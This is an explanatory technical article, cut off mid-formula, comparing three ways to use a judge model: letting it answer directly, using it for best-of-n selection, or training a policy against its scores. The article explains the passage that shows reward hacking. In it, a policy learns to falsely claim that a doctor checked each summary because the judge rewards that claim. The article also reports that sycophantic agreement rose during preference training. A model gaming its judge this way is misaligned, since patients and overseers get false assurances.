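# Using a judge model directly as a policy versus training a policy against it

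## Judges, policies and the ways to get from one to the other

A judge model is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers use judges in place of human raters, whose time is expensive. Some judges grade finished systems, and others provide the signal used to train new ones. The second use matters most for tasks with no answer key. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but not whether a letter to a patient is clear. Yue and Vance (2026) write in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that developers usually train against a judge on such tasks because they hope its knowledge will pass to the model.

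The model that produces the outputs is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Formally, a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and sampling an answer means drawing one from that distribution.

Suppose a hospital wants plain-language summaries of its discharge letters and has a judge model that can tell a good summary from a bad one. The hospital could train a second model on the judge's verdicts, but two other options take less work. The judge may be able to write the summaries itself, or an ordinary language model could write ten versions and the judge could pick the best. For a small hospital, one of these may well be the right choice. The choice depends largely on what kind of judge the hospital has.

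### Two kinds of judge

A *reward model* returns a number. Its builders take a language model, remove the last layer (the one that turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, or word fragment) and put in a small layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They then show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

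$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead then corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a score of 4.2 means very little until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

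A reward model cannot write. The only way to get an answer out of it is to feed it strings until one scores well, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about verifiers in general. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens. On paper a reward model does define a policy, which Swamy and colleagues write as

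$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y'))}$$

but the sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for real text. Even a computer that could score every string might well hand back nonsense, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and has to extrapolate on everything else. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, see the same problem in training, where a changing policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the judge's data. This is one good reason to start from a model that already writes sensibly.

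A *generative judge* keeps its last layer and gives its verdict as text. The most common kind, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), is the "LLM-as-a-judge", a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers. The prompt contains the grading instructions, the question and one or two answers. The model typically writes a short justification and ends with a grade, or with "A", "B" or "tie". It needs no special training, and changing the criteria means editing the prompt.

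Developers often add a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a given prompt. For a discharge summary, the rubric might include "names every new drug" and "says when to call a doctor", with more weight on the first. As *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the method, the judge checks the items and a program adds up the points, which turns a vague preference into a single number.

Standard training algorithms need a score for each answer, which is awkward to get from a generative judge that has no rubric or grading scale and only compares answers. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer and use the probability the judge assigns to the verdict "A" as the score. This often fails when the judge reasons before deciding, because the probabilities collapse and become a poor measure of how much better one answer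 is. *RRC* instead counts how many rival answers each answer beats. It estimates that ranking $m$ answers takes on the order of $m \log m$ comparisons, or $m \times k$ if the judge compares each answer only with $k$ fixed anchor answers. The second method needs fewer comparisons only when $k$ is below $\log m$. For sixteen answers, the first takes about 64 comparisons and the second takes 32 with two anchors.

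A reward model avoids all this. It reads the answer once and writes nothing, so it takes little compute to run. However, *Z-Reward* (2026) notes that, for judges of images, a single number can compress a subjective judgment too far. The most important difference for the hospital is that a generative judge can also act as a policy and write summaries itself, though they are not guaranteed to be as good as its verdicts.

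### Four options

A developer can use a judge in four ways, and it makes sense to try the easiest first. The simplest is to have the judge do the task itself. In *best-of-n*, the developer draws $n$ answers from a policy and returns the one the judge scores highest. In *guided search*, the developer uses the judge's scores on partial answers to choose which ones to extend. Finally, the developer can use the scores as rewards in training, which changes the policy's weights until it produces high-scoring answers without the judge's help.

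| Option | What it needs | Cost per answer | Cost paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge answers | A generative judge | One answer from the judge model | Writing a prompt |
| The judge picks | Any policy that gives varied answers; a judge of finished answers | $n$ answers and $n$ scores, or more calls if the judge only compares pairs | Almost nothing if both models exist |
| The judge steers a search | A policy that can continue a partial answer; a judge of partial answers | All branches, including the discarded ones, and a score for each branch at each step | Often a judge trained on labelled steps |
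| The judge's scores train a policy | Access to the policy's weights; a set of prompts; training hardware | One answer, no judge | The whole training run: sampling, scoring and updating |

The method in the third row requires more of the judge than the one in the second, because the judge must score partial answers. Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards for a complete answer from rewards for each step of reasoning, and a judge trained only on complete answers may score partial ones poorly. Lambert describes the usual remedy, a *process reward model*, which learns from labels that someone has to supply for the individual steps.

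Only training moves most of the computation from use to preparation. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters on mathematics, sampling 32 answers to each of 16 prompts, or 512 answers, for every update. They estimate that reproducing their final results takes up to 1,000 hours on H200 chips, Nvidia's data-center processors. The whole project, including failed runs, used about 8,000 GPU hours. These figures don't include running a separate judge, because the rewards came from a majority vote among the answers.

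A thousand updates of that size draw 512,000 answers. Best-of-16 draws fifteen more answers per request than plain sampling, so its extra answers would reach that total after about 34,000 requests. The real break-even point is later, because this count leaves out the compute for the weight updates. On compute alone, a hospital with fifty letters a day would need nearly two years to reach 34,000 requests and should probably let the judge pick. A chatbot with millions of users would get there quickly and should probably train a policy.

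### What reinforcement learning on scores does

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the policy a prompt and samples several answers, and the judge scores each one. The program then changes the policy's weights slightly, so that answers with above-average scores become a little more probable and answers with below-average scores a little less. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the size and direction of each answer's adjustment are set by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 get values of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The process repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The policy never sees an example answer and learns only from the scores, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream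 Utility* (2026) counts such groups when it compares judges for this reason. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which requires keeping a frozen copy of that model in memory alongside the policy and the judge. After training, the policy runs without either of them.

### Rewards, distance and coverage

The hospital wants patients to understand their treatment. That understanding is the *true reward*, the quality the developer cares about, and no instrument can measure it from a summary's text. The *proxy reward* is the judge's score, such as 8 out of 10 for this morning's summary. Selection and training both maximize the proxy, so they improve the true reward only to the extent that it rises with the proxy.

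To find out whether they do, researchers use a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent evaluator that takes no part in selection or training. This could be two doctors who read a hundred of the summaries. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, only to grade the trained policies. Some studies, including *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), call this a gold-standard judge, though a reference judge that is itself a model also makes errors.

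The *base policy* is the policy before any optimization against the judge, such as the off-the-shelf model that the hospital downloaded. *KL divergence* measures how far an optimized policy's output distribution has moved from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over answers sampled from the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the base policy wrote half its summaries in a formal tone and half in a friendly one, and the new policy writes only the friendly kind, otherwise unchanged. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If only one in a thousand of the base policy's summaries had been friendly, it would be $\log 1000$,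 or about 6.9, because the divergence is large when the new policy moves to things the base policy hardly ever did.

*Coverage* is the probability the base policy already gives to good answers. If one summary in ten is good, coverage is 10%. Coverage determines *pass@n*, the chance that at least one of $n$ sampled answers is correct. For a single prompt with a success rate of $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^n$, so sixteen samples give about 81% when $p$ is 10%, but only 0.16% when $p$ is 0.01%. No way of picking among the samples can succeed more often than pass@n, because even a perfect judge can only choose an answer that was sampled.

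*Overoptimization* means optimizing the proxy reward past the point at which the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. The hospital's judge gives higher scores to thorough summaries, so the summaries grow from one page to four. The score keeps rising, but patients stop reading. *Exploitation*, a narrower term, means gaining proxy reward through the judge's errors instead of through better outputs. If the judge adds a point whenever a summary says a doctor has checked it, a policy can learn to add that claim to every summary, whether or not it is true.

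The *exchange rate* compares selection with training. It is the smallest $n$ at which best-of-n from the base policy matches one sample from the trained policy. For example, if the judge has to pick from eight of the base policy's summaries to match one of the trained policy's, the exchange rate is eight.

### The generation-verification gap

None of this is worth the trouble unless the judge can recognize good answers more often than the policy produces them. The *generation-verification gap* puts a number on that. Following the definition of Shafayat and colleagues, take the accuracy after selecting among $n$ answers and subtract the accuracy of a single answer:

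$$\text{gap}(n) = \text{Acc}_{\text{select}}(n) - \text{Acc}_{\text{single}}$$

If a policy is right 40% of the time, and the judge's pick from eight of its answers is right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. A judge that picks at random has a gap of zero, and one that tends to score wrong answers above right ones has a negative gap. The gap depends on both the judge and the policy. The same judge may have a large gap with a weak policy and none with a strong one, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

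*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version for answers that can be better or worse instead of right or wrong. It is the average quality of the policy's answers after reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus the average before. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, because a policy that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity, pass@n minus the accuracy after selection, which is the part the judge fails to capture. A better judge makes this quantity smaller and the one in the formula above larger.

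The gap matters for training as well as for picking answers. In the framework of Song and colleagues, one round of training on reweighted answers improves the policy by at least the gap minus any loss from copying those answers imperfectly. If the gap is zero, this bound does not guarantee any improvement.

A reward model learns from preference data, and a developer could train the policy on the same data directly. Swamy and colleagues ask why anyone would train a judge first, since by information theory the extra step can only lose information. The explanation they find best supported is that the rule for recognizing a good answer is often simpler than the rule for producing one, and therefore easier to learn from the same examples. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to know that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, which a few examples can teach, while a policy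 has to know which way to turn in every cell. Swamy and colleagues bring up the maze for a different hypothesis, though, that judges can learn from a wider range of data than policies can, which their own summarization experiments did not support. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the people who supply the data also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

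This argument applies to many tasks, but not all. When a question has many correct answers, a policy needs to find only one, while a judge has to tell right answers from wrong ones even when they are borderline. Generating can then be easier than judging, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* explains. Factual recall is disputed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier work that found no gap between generating and judging there, and argues that whether one appears depends on how much exposure the model has had to the facts. To find out whether a judge is worth having for a particular policy, a developer therefore has to measure the gap on the task itself, using answers whose quality somebody has checked by other means.

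## Asking the judge to do the task itself

A developer whose judge is a language model should start by asking it to do the task itself. The hospital would give its judge the discharge letters and ask for summaries instead of grades. This needs no training and takes perhaps a day. The result is useful even if the hospital later chooses another method, because a more expensive method is only justified if it performs better.

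### Running the comparison

The developer collects a few hundred prompts from the real task that neither model has trained on, and has both the judge and the base policy answer them. If the grading prompt has a rubric, both models should get it, since otherwise the effect of a better prompt could be mistaken for that of a better model. A reference judge then compares the two answers to each prompt, with no labels showing which model wrote which.

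The reference judge should compare every pair of answers twice, once in each order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared answers this way, its verdicts changed with the order on 58.3% of the instances from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and on 50.7% of those from the more technical Arena-Hard. A developer can count such pairs as ties.

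Two hundred prompts are enough to find a large difference. If the judge's answers win 60% of the comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If they win 55%, ruling out an even match takes about 400 prompts.

The reference judge also has to be independent of the judge under test. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on text from three strong models, had the same three models compare the students, and found that each judge favored students trained on its own text. A model that grades its own answers is even more closely related to what it grades. The hospital should use two doctors as the reference judge, or at least a model from another company.

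Finally, a judge with 32 billion parameters needs roughly four and a half times as much compute per token as a policy with seven billion. The difference hardly matters for fifty letters a day, so a hospital whose judge wins the comparison can use it directly and not train a policy.

### Do good judges give good answers?

Models that judge well are often good at the task too, but the evidence is about rankings of models, not about any particular judge. Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers, then by how often their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.839 on AlpacaEval and 0.971 on Arena-Hard, where 1 means identical order. These figures exclude pairs on which GPT-4o's verdicts were inconsistent, and the correlation was much lower when those pairs were included.

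*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found the same tendency on tasks with known answers. Models that solved more problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming were usually better at judging other models' solutions too. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) disagrees in part. It found only a weak correlation between answering and judging under standard evaluation, and the two were well correlated only when the judge used its own answer as a reference. The reason may be that many judges grade on a quick impression and don't use everything they know.

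A judge several times larger than the policy will probably write better answers, but a judge of the same size tuned only for grading may not. In work on self-improvement, the judge and the base policy are often the same model with two different prompts. In that case there is nothing to test, because the judge's answers are the base policy's answers.

### Training a smaller model on the judge's answers

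Suppose the judge wins but costs too much to run for every request. The developer can have it answer a large set of prompts once and train a smaller model to imitate the results. This is *distillation*, with the judge as teacher and the smaller model as student. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the student $\pi$ to make the teacher's answers as probable as possible, by minimizing

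$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

over pairs of a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$. The judge gives no scores at all here.

Distillation replaces repeated use of a large model with one-time training of a smaller one. In *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to use tools, generating the teacher's examples took about an hour on eight H100 chips. According to the paper, the saving depends on how many requests follow and how much cheaper the student is to run.

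*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small student models learn more from a modest teacher's short reasoning than from a very strong teacher's long reasoning. The strong teacher's text may be too long or complex for the student to learn from. Asking the judge for short, plain answers, or trying a second, smaller teacher, may therefore help.

Another problem with imitation is that the student trains on the teacher's text but, when in use, has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student generate text and the teacher score it, which makes the method closely related to reinforcement learning. It takes more compute because the student has to generate new text throughout training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared it with ordinary distillation on students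 of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found some benefit on harder tasks. The learning rate mattered substantially more, and so did the direction of the KL divergence (whether training mainly penalizes the student for missing what the teacher would write, or for writing what the teacher would not). A developer can reasonably start with ordinary distillation and tune it properly before trying on-policy distillation.

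### Should the judge supply answers or verdicts?

A strong model can act as a teacher that writes answers or as a critic that ranks them. Around 2023, many developers of open models used both approaches. They fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, and reported large gains from the second step. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gains came from changing the model rather than the method.

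The study used a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, to train several base models of the time from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the first arm, each model imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts. In the second, it imitated answers to 10% of the prompts and learned from a critic's preferences on the other 90%. The uneven split was fair because, in a test with Llama 7B, imitation on all the prompts was barely better than imitation on 10% of them.

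For each preference, the critic compared an answer from the teacher with one from the student. The student then trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The evaluator then compared each finished model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model and recorded how often the finished model won.

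Sharma and colleagues trained student models to imitate GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from a critic, either GPT-4 or Claude. The preference step raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most base models, in line with the gains others had reported. But students trained only to imitate the critic's own answers did as well or better for every base model. Adding preference training to a student that already imitated GPT-4 brought little or no improvement, so the earlier gain came mostly from making up for a weak teacher.

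The researchers illustrate one likely reason with a small simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. For another, a reward function $\hat r$ learns from preferences over 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, and the new policy is

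$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,\exp\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

This multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its learned reward. The second policy improves on the student but remains well below the imitator, because the student almost never produced an answer as good as the teacher's for preference training to reinforce. This is the problem of low coverage from the previous section. A smaller $\beta$ would favour high-scoring answers more strongly, but it would also amplify the effect of any errors in $\hat r$. If the student already gave some answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could overtake imitation.

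Coverage can't be the full explanation, though. Llama 7B gained little from preferences, so Sharma and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, the better model, and trained Mistral on pairs from Llama. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, and Mistral's fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. The base model mattered far more than which model's answers the critic had compared.

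The same model, with the same prompt, served as both critic and evaluator, which makes the main result harder to trust. This setup should favor preference training, which optimizes exactly what the evaluator measures, as Sharma and colleagues point out. But it also favors the models trained by imitation, because they learned from the evaluator's own text. *Preference Leakage* measured this bias a year later. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and an unrelated evaluator would have been better.

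Using DPO also limits what the experiment can show. In standard DPO, the critic's comparisons are collected once, before training, so the student gets no feedback on the new mistakes it makes as it changes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training mostly reweights behavior the model already has. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in which the judge keeps scoring new answers. It also doesn't carry over to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them, whereas a language model may need more compute to read and compare two long answers than to write one.

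### The same question with later models

The results for *Olmo 3*, an open language model from late 2025, look at first like the opposite of the 2024 finding. Its developers started with a seven-billion-parameter version that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, lowered the average to 64.5. When they instead trained it on preference pairs, with the same answers as the preferred half and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9.

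The teacher was not weak, since Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. The developers guess that the student had already learned from better text. By then it had trained on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning from strong models such as DeepSeek R1, while the students in the 2024 experiment had come straight from pretraining. Both results fit the view that imitation is the best first step but eventually stops helping. If so, another batch of the judge's answers is unlikely to help a developer who has already distilled heavily.

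No judge ranked those pairs, either. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had already matched Tülu 3, a leading open model of its size, using pairs from two small models and the same assumption. The original Tülu 3 recipe used verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. A judge's verdicts may still improve things that benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled during preference training. The rate was lower after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged than after training only on pairs chosen by model size.

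Reinforcement learning, the last stage, raised the average on the ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 71.9 for the imitation-only model and from 72.7 to 74.1 for the preference-trained model, in single runs. The rewards came partly from programs and partly from a judge, which was again Qwen3 32B, but with its reasoning mode off. With that mode on, the judge itself averaged 83.2, nine points above the finished student. Somebody who only wanted good answers and could run a model more than four times the size would have done better to use the judge. Training a student still made sense for the Olmo developers, who wanted a small, fully open model.

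Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, isolated the last step more cleanly. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model has to find out why a training job has failed, and a program gives partial credit for each correct part of the answer. Their student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On 200 hard tasks from the same source as the training data, they report these average scores out of 100:

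| Training | Hard tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5 |
| Imitation of 1,200 correct answers | 82.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83.0 |

Imitation added 51.9 points. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.51) on the 180 hard tasks that involve calculations or interacting faults, the comparison the researchers had fixed in advance. On tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants, it added 0.33 points, with an interval that just excludes zero.

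Training on the scores gained few of the 17 points still available on the hard tasks. After imitation, the student tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully solved, three separate attempts got identical scores, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Sagtani and Garg's hypothesis that this limited the gains seems a good one. Developers can check for the problem with little compute before starting reinforcement learning, by sampling a few answers per prompt and seeing whether the scores differ.

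The study is small: one model, one random seed, 60 training steps and $8.69 of computing. Its conditions were also more favorable than a judge could provide. The demonstrations came from the program that generated the tasks, so they were correct by construction, and the grader made no subjective judgments. A judge would make errors both in its answers, which would hurt imitation, and in its scores, which would hurt reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show which method would be hurt more. Its practice of measuring the gain from each stage separately does carry over. If Sagtani and Garg had compared only the first and last rows of the table, they could have credited reinforcement learning with 52 points that came almost entirely from imitation.

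### A model that learned only to judge

The judges so far have been general-purpose models that could obviously write. A developer may instead have a model trained specifically to grade. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* that training their model to judge also made it better at doing tasks itself.

They started with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, and about 40,000 examples. Each example contained an image, a question, two answers from different models, and a label from a human or a GPT model marking the better answer. They removed GPT's written reasons from the original data so that the model would have to work out its own. They trained it with GRPO, basing nine tenths of the reward on giving the right verdict and one tenth on reasoning before answering and marking the final answer in the required format. The model never got a reward in this training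 for answering a question about an image itself.

Its average over the benchmarks nevertheless rose from 54.28 to 57.38. The paper's headline figure of 5.7% is this 3.1-point gain as a percentage of the starting score. Two of the benchmarks test judging, but the gain over the other 22 is still about 3.0 points. A sister model, trained instead on 70,000 ordinary tasks, scored 56.7 on those 22, compared with 56.4 for the judge. Wang and colleagues also report improvements from the same training with two other base models.

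Part of the explanation is that the training also taught the model to reason before answering, which helps with many tasks whether or not the model has learned anything about judging. Wang and colleagues tested this with two controls. One only prompted the original model to reason first, and the other trained it with a reward for the format alone.

| Version of the model | Image reasoning | General visual questions | Judging |
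|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answers directly | 42.1 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| Original, prompted to reason first | 43.2 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| Trained on format alone | 43.9 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and format | 45.8 | 60.7 | 68.1 |

On image reasoning, the format accounts for 1.8 of the 3.7 points gained. On general visual questions it accounts for nothing, since both controls did worse than the original. The researchers think the rest comes from better perception. To decide which of two descriptions fits a picture, a model has to look for details and notice invented ones, and this skill is just as useful for answering questions. That is plausible, but the labels also brought in knowledge from people and from GPT, so the gain did not come from the model alone. A run with shuffled labels would help separate the two effects.

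The results depended on the training method. Training the original model to imitate the judging data, including GPT's reasons, lowered its overall average to 53.56. Even with reinforcement learning, performance on ordinary tasks peaked at about step 350 of 400 and then declined. Although training on judging helped with ordinary tasks, training on ordinary tasks lowered the sister model's judging score to 57.2, from the original's 61.3.

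Wang and colleagues also had the trained judge pick among its own answers. It wrote 128 answers to each question and chose one through a knockout tournament of 127 pairwise comparisons. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 54.9 for a single answer to 64.0. Taking the most common answer gave 58.3, and having the original model pick gave 59.4, so just over half of the gain depended on the training in judging. At least one of the 128 answers was correct 93.9% of the time, but this ceiling overstates the model's ability, because many of the questions are multiple choice and 128 attempts will often include the right letter by luck.

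### Where models judge better than they answer

The jump from 54.9 to 64.0 shows that the model could recognize better answers than it usually gave. Researchers can measure this kind of gap most clearly for factual knowledge, where they can control what a model is trained on.

*The Future of Facts* taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models from four families. At regular intervals, it tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could tell if a proposed answer was right. In every family, models became able to check answers before they were able to state the facts. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. The gap between checking and stating therefore appears when a model has half learned or half forgotten a fact.

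Large commercial models show the same pattern with real facts. They were tested on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, three kinds of fact that the web covers in decreasing detail. The models could neither give nor check answers about the most obscure facts. They could do both for well-covered facts, so there was little to gain from judging. For facts in between, they were better at checking answers than giving them. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time, but when judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

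The raw numbers understate the gap in one way and overstate it in another. A lucky guess almost never gets an exact basketball score right, while a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so 50% accuracy on exact scores is much better than 50% on yes-or-no questions. But checking is useful only if somebody proposes the right score. If every proposed score is wrong, a good checker can only reject them all. When two people disagree and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 would, by the paper's calculation, accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it would accept both scores or neither.

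More reasoning did not meaningfully improve the answers. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps than the large ones, and they had lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept correct ones. A student model distilled from a judge may therefore not be able to replace it as a grader.

Sometimes models are better at answering than at judging answers. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. So if the recommended dose of a drug changes, a model might write the new dose in its own summaries but still approve a summary with the old one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that most studies find checking easier than generating, but it discusses an exception from software testing, where language models were better at writing a test's expected result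 than at telling which expected results were correct. In such cases, the judge's own answers may be more useful than its judgments of other answers.

### When this option fails

A judge may give good verdicts because it has information that a model doing the task would not have. In Olmo 3's training, some of the chat prompts came with a reference answer, and the judge scored each response by comparing it with that reference. Accurate scoring under those conditions is weak evidence that the judge could write a good answer without the reference. A judge that reads a program's test results can also tell that the program is broken without knowing how to fix it.

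The trial has to match the conditions of real use. If the reference answer will not be available when patients' letters arrive, the developer must remove it before asking the judge to act. However, the developer can often give the actor the same tools as the judge. For example, a judge that can run code may program well once it can run its own code and try again.

The trial can't include a judge that returns only numbers, unless it is one of the special reward models that are mathematically already policies (discussed again under training). The developer could look for a generative judge of similar quality, but if the reward model is clearly the better judge, it makes more sense to keep it and find another model to write the answers.

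A judge that writes badly but judges well can still be useful for selecting answers, as long as another model, or the judge itself on repeated attempts, sometimes produces a good one. The judge's own single answers may be worse than the base policy's, and distilling them would only produce a model that is cheaper to run but has the same weakness.

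## Sampling several answers and letting the judge pick

For a prompt $x$, best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Have the judge score each one, which gives $r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_n)$.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

The policy has to sample with some randomness, or the hospital will get $n$ copies of the same summary. Since no summary depends on another, the hospital can generate them all at once, which takes little longer than generating one. The method doesn't change the policy's weights, so it also works with a commercial model that the hospital can only access over the internet.

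### How far selection moves the policy

Always returning the judge's favorite changes the distribution of answers, as if the hospital had a new policy $\pi_n$. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the base policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, give each possible answer a percentile $u$, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of $n$ lands at or below $u$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

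$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Judge prefers the pick to a fresh answer | Best possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.3 standard deviations |

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. The third column is $n/(n+1)$, because if the hospital draws one extra answer, that answer has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the best of them all. The last column assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the judge is perfect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives that the gain then grows roughly with $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is very slow. Going from 16 answers to 64 quadruples the compute and adds at most about half a standard deviation.

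Researchers treated the KL formula as exact for several years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that answers are spread smoothly over the percentiles, which is false if the policy often gives the same answer twice. Suppose a policy says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the judge prefers "yes". Best-of-n returns "yes" with probability $1-2^{-n}$, and even if it always did, the divergence would only be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 for $n = 64$ and keeps growing as $n$ increases.

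If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For page-long summaries, where $\delta$ might be one in a million, the error at $n = 16$ is below 0.0005 nats. For multiple-choice questions the formula can be much too high, and using it to compare best-of-n with a trained policy at equal divergence will overstate how far best-of-n has moved. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different proof that also covers models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

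### Why more answers stop helping

None of these formulas include the true reward. To see how a judge's errors affect the result, suppose half of the policy's summaries list the patient's drugs correctly. The judge accepts 80% of the correct summaries and 30% of the incorrect ones. The hospital returns an accepted summary if there is one, and otherwise any rejected one.

Out of 100 summaries, the judge accepts 40 right ones and 15 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted summary is right is

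$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 72.7\%$$

The judge rejects the other 45, of which 10 are right, or 22.2%. It rejects all $n$ summaries with probability $0.45^n$, so the overall accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}(n) = (1 - 0.45^n) \times 0.727 + 0.45^n \times 0.222$$

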